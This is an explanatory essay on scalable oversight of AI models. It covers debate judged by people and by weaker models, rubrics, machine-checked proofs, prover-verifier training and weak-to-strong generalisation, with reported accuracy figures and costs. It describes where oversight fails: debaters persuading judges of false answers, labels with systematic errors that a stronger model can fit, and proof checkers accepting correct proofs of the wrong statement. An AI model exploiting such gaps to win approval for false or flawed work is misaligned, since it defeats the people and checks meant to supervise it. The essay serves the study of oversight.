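In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person judges between them. This is meant to expose false claims the judge would miss, because each debater should know enough to spot the other's errors and has a reason to point them out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on 507 people in five experiments. The judges chose between one true and one false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

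Judges who read a debate raised their scores from 41.3% to 57.6%. The scores of those who questioned a single adviser, which might be defending either statement, fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore helped more than advice did, although the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Judging by the size of the groups, a nine-point difference between their final scores would arise by chance about one time in four.

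A debate of six 100-word turns takes about two and a half minutes to read at four words a second, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time gives a weak label. If judges were that accurate on every question, a majority vote would need about 115 of them, and nearly five hours of reading in total, to be right 95% of the time.

Pooling verdicts from small groups of judges and using their stated confidence both improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several judges, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss a debate before deciding did not help. Across the debate experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time, but 75% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. These made up about 28% of the judgments, so a developer who kept only those would pay for nearly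 four labels for each one used.

Earlier experiments found much larger gains when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which debate raised the accuracy of weaker judges from 60% to 88%, but adds that such gains shrink or vanish in other settings. That makes sense if the gains come largely from quotations, because a judge can check a quotation without understanding the subject. In Jain and colleagues' study, one round of opposing AI arguments did no better than giving raters no help, and significantly worse than showing them the evidence alone. Recchia and colleagues found no overall gain from showing people arguments for both answers, but people who saw them were more often right when the model's own answer was wrong.

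Replacing the human judges with cheaper models makes the results unpredictable. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3's from 72% to 48%. Debate may also work less well as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which examines debate as a way of producing training labels, cites a study of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

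### Rubrics and reference answers

An expert can write a rubric for each prompt and leave the marking to less qualified raters or software. The expert then works once per prompt instead of once per answer. Suppose an expert takes two hours to write the rubric and a rater takes 15 minutes to mark one answer. Judging a single pair then takes 150 minutes, longer than the 109 minutes of a first GDPval review. Judging ten answers to the same prompt takes 270 minutes, against 545 for five separate reviews. A rubric therefore saves time when a developer judges many answers to one prompt, but not when each prompt has only a single pair.

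Rubrics may also leave out what an expert can see. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers ordered answers less accurately when they used criteria than when they compared the answers. A more specific reference seems to work better. McAleese and colleagues' contractors agreed more often about critiques when they could read a description of the known bug. But a rubric or reference covers only what its writer expected, and a strong model may make mistakes that nobody expected.

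### Proofs that a machine can check

For some mathematics, software can do almost all of the rater's work. A proof assistant such as Lean checks that each step of a proof written in its language follows from the ones before. If it accepts a proof, a rater doesn't need to follow the argument to know that it is valid.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026), OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 14 years to check them all. Few people could check any given manuscript, because the checker must know its area of mathematics.

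Formal proofs shorten this queue but don't eliminate it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Someone also has to judge whether the result is interesting and well explained, which is what a preference label would record. Few other subjects allow this kind of check. A legal opinion or a marketing plan, for example, has no formal version for a program to verify.

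Training can also make ordinary answers easier to check. Leike described an experiment on grade-school mathematics in which one model tried to convince a small verifier of correct solutions and another tried to convince it of incorrect ones, while the verifier learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged them more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people's accuracy fell. However, the model trained to convince the verifier of correct solutions solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggested letting it work the problem out first and then write a readable solution, but his team hadn't tried that.

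### Training a strong model on weak labels

All of these aids are meant to improve the label. Weak-to-strong training instead uses poor labels and depends on the stronger model learning more from them than the labeller knew. Researchers at OpenAI tested the idea with a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of a model more capable than people. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of the data, used it to label the other half, and trained the large model on those labels. Then they compared the large model with a copy trained on correct labels.

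One natural measure of success is the share of the gap that the student closes:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a test accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Leike reported that students did clearly better than their supervisors on a range of standard language tasks, but did not reach the ceiling. On reward modelling, where the task is to predict which answer people prefer, even students far larger than their supervisors barely outperformed them. He took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback won't keep working as models overtake the people who label their answers. He also stressed that the experiment was an analogy, since people differ from small models.

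Human raters make both random and systematic errors, and the difference probably matters a great deal. If labels are wrong at random on 30% of pairs, a student with enough pairs can still learn the right rule, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones on every kind of pair. If the wrong labels are all on pairs where the worse answer is longer, the student can fit them perfectly by learning to prefer length in those cases.

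Weak-to-strong training can therefore clean up noisy labels, but the published results don't support using it in place of human supervision for preferences. A developer would also struggle to tell whether it had worked. The published experiments measured the student's success against correct labels, which are missing where people most need the method.

### Whether judging stays easier than doing

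Leike's case for optimism and Lambert's reason for collecting preferences both start from the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If a model helps with the evaluation, the person must evaluate the helper's work, which should be easier again, and a second helper could assist with that. Each step would extend the range of work that people can supervise. In GDPval, experts took far less time to review a task than to do it, which supports the starting idea.

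Recchia and colleagues doubt that the evidence for teams of people and models will carry over to stronger models. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy works only while people can answer questions that the model gets wrong.

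Broader evidence supports this. Margondai and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments, mostly with older and simpler systems. People working with AI did better than either alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one study they cite, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These experiments mostly measured how well people reach answers, not how well they label them, but a rater who can't tell when to trust an AI helper has the same problem in both tasks.

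Researchers don't agree on whether people can still judge language models' answers without help. McAleese, Leike and colleagues wrote in 2024 that typical people could no longer do so consistently. In a talk that year, Leike said that people hired to look at chatbot answers could usually tell whether they were good. Both claims may be right, since a person can judge the general quality of an answer and still miss a bug.

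The advantage is most secure when a fault is quick to confirm once found, as with a bug, an invented quotation or an invalid step in a proof. It is weakest when the fault is an omission. To confirm that a review of medical research has left out no important trial, a rater has to search about as widely as the reviewer did, and a critic that searched the same way would miss any trial the review missed. For such work, a developer can still pay a second expert to do the task independently and compare the results, at roughly the full cost of doing it again.
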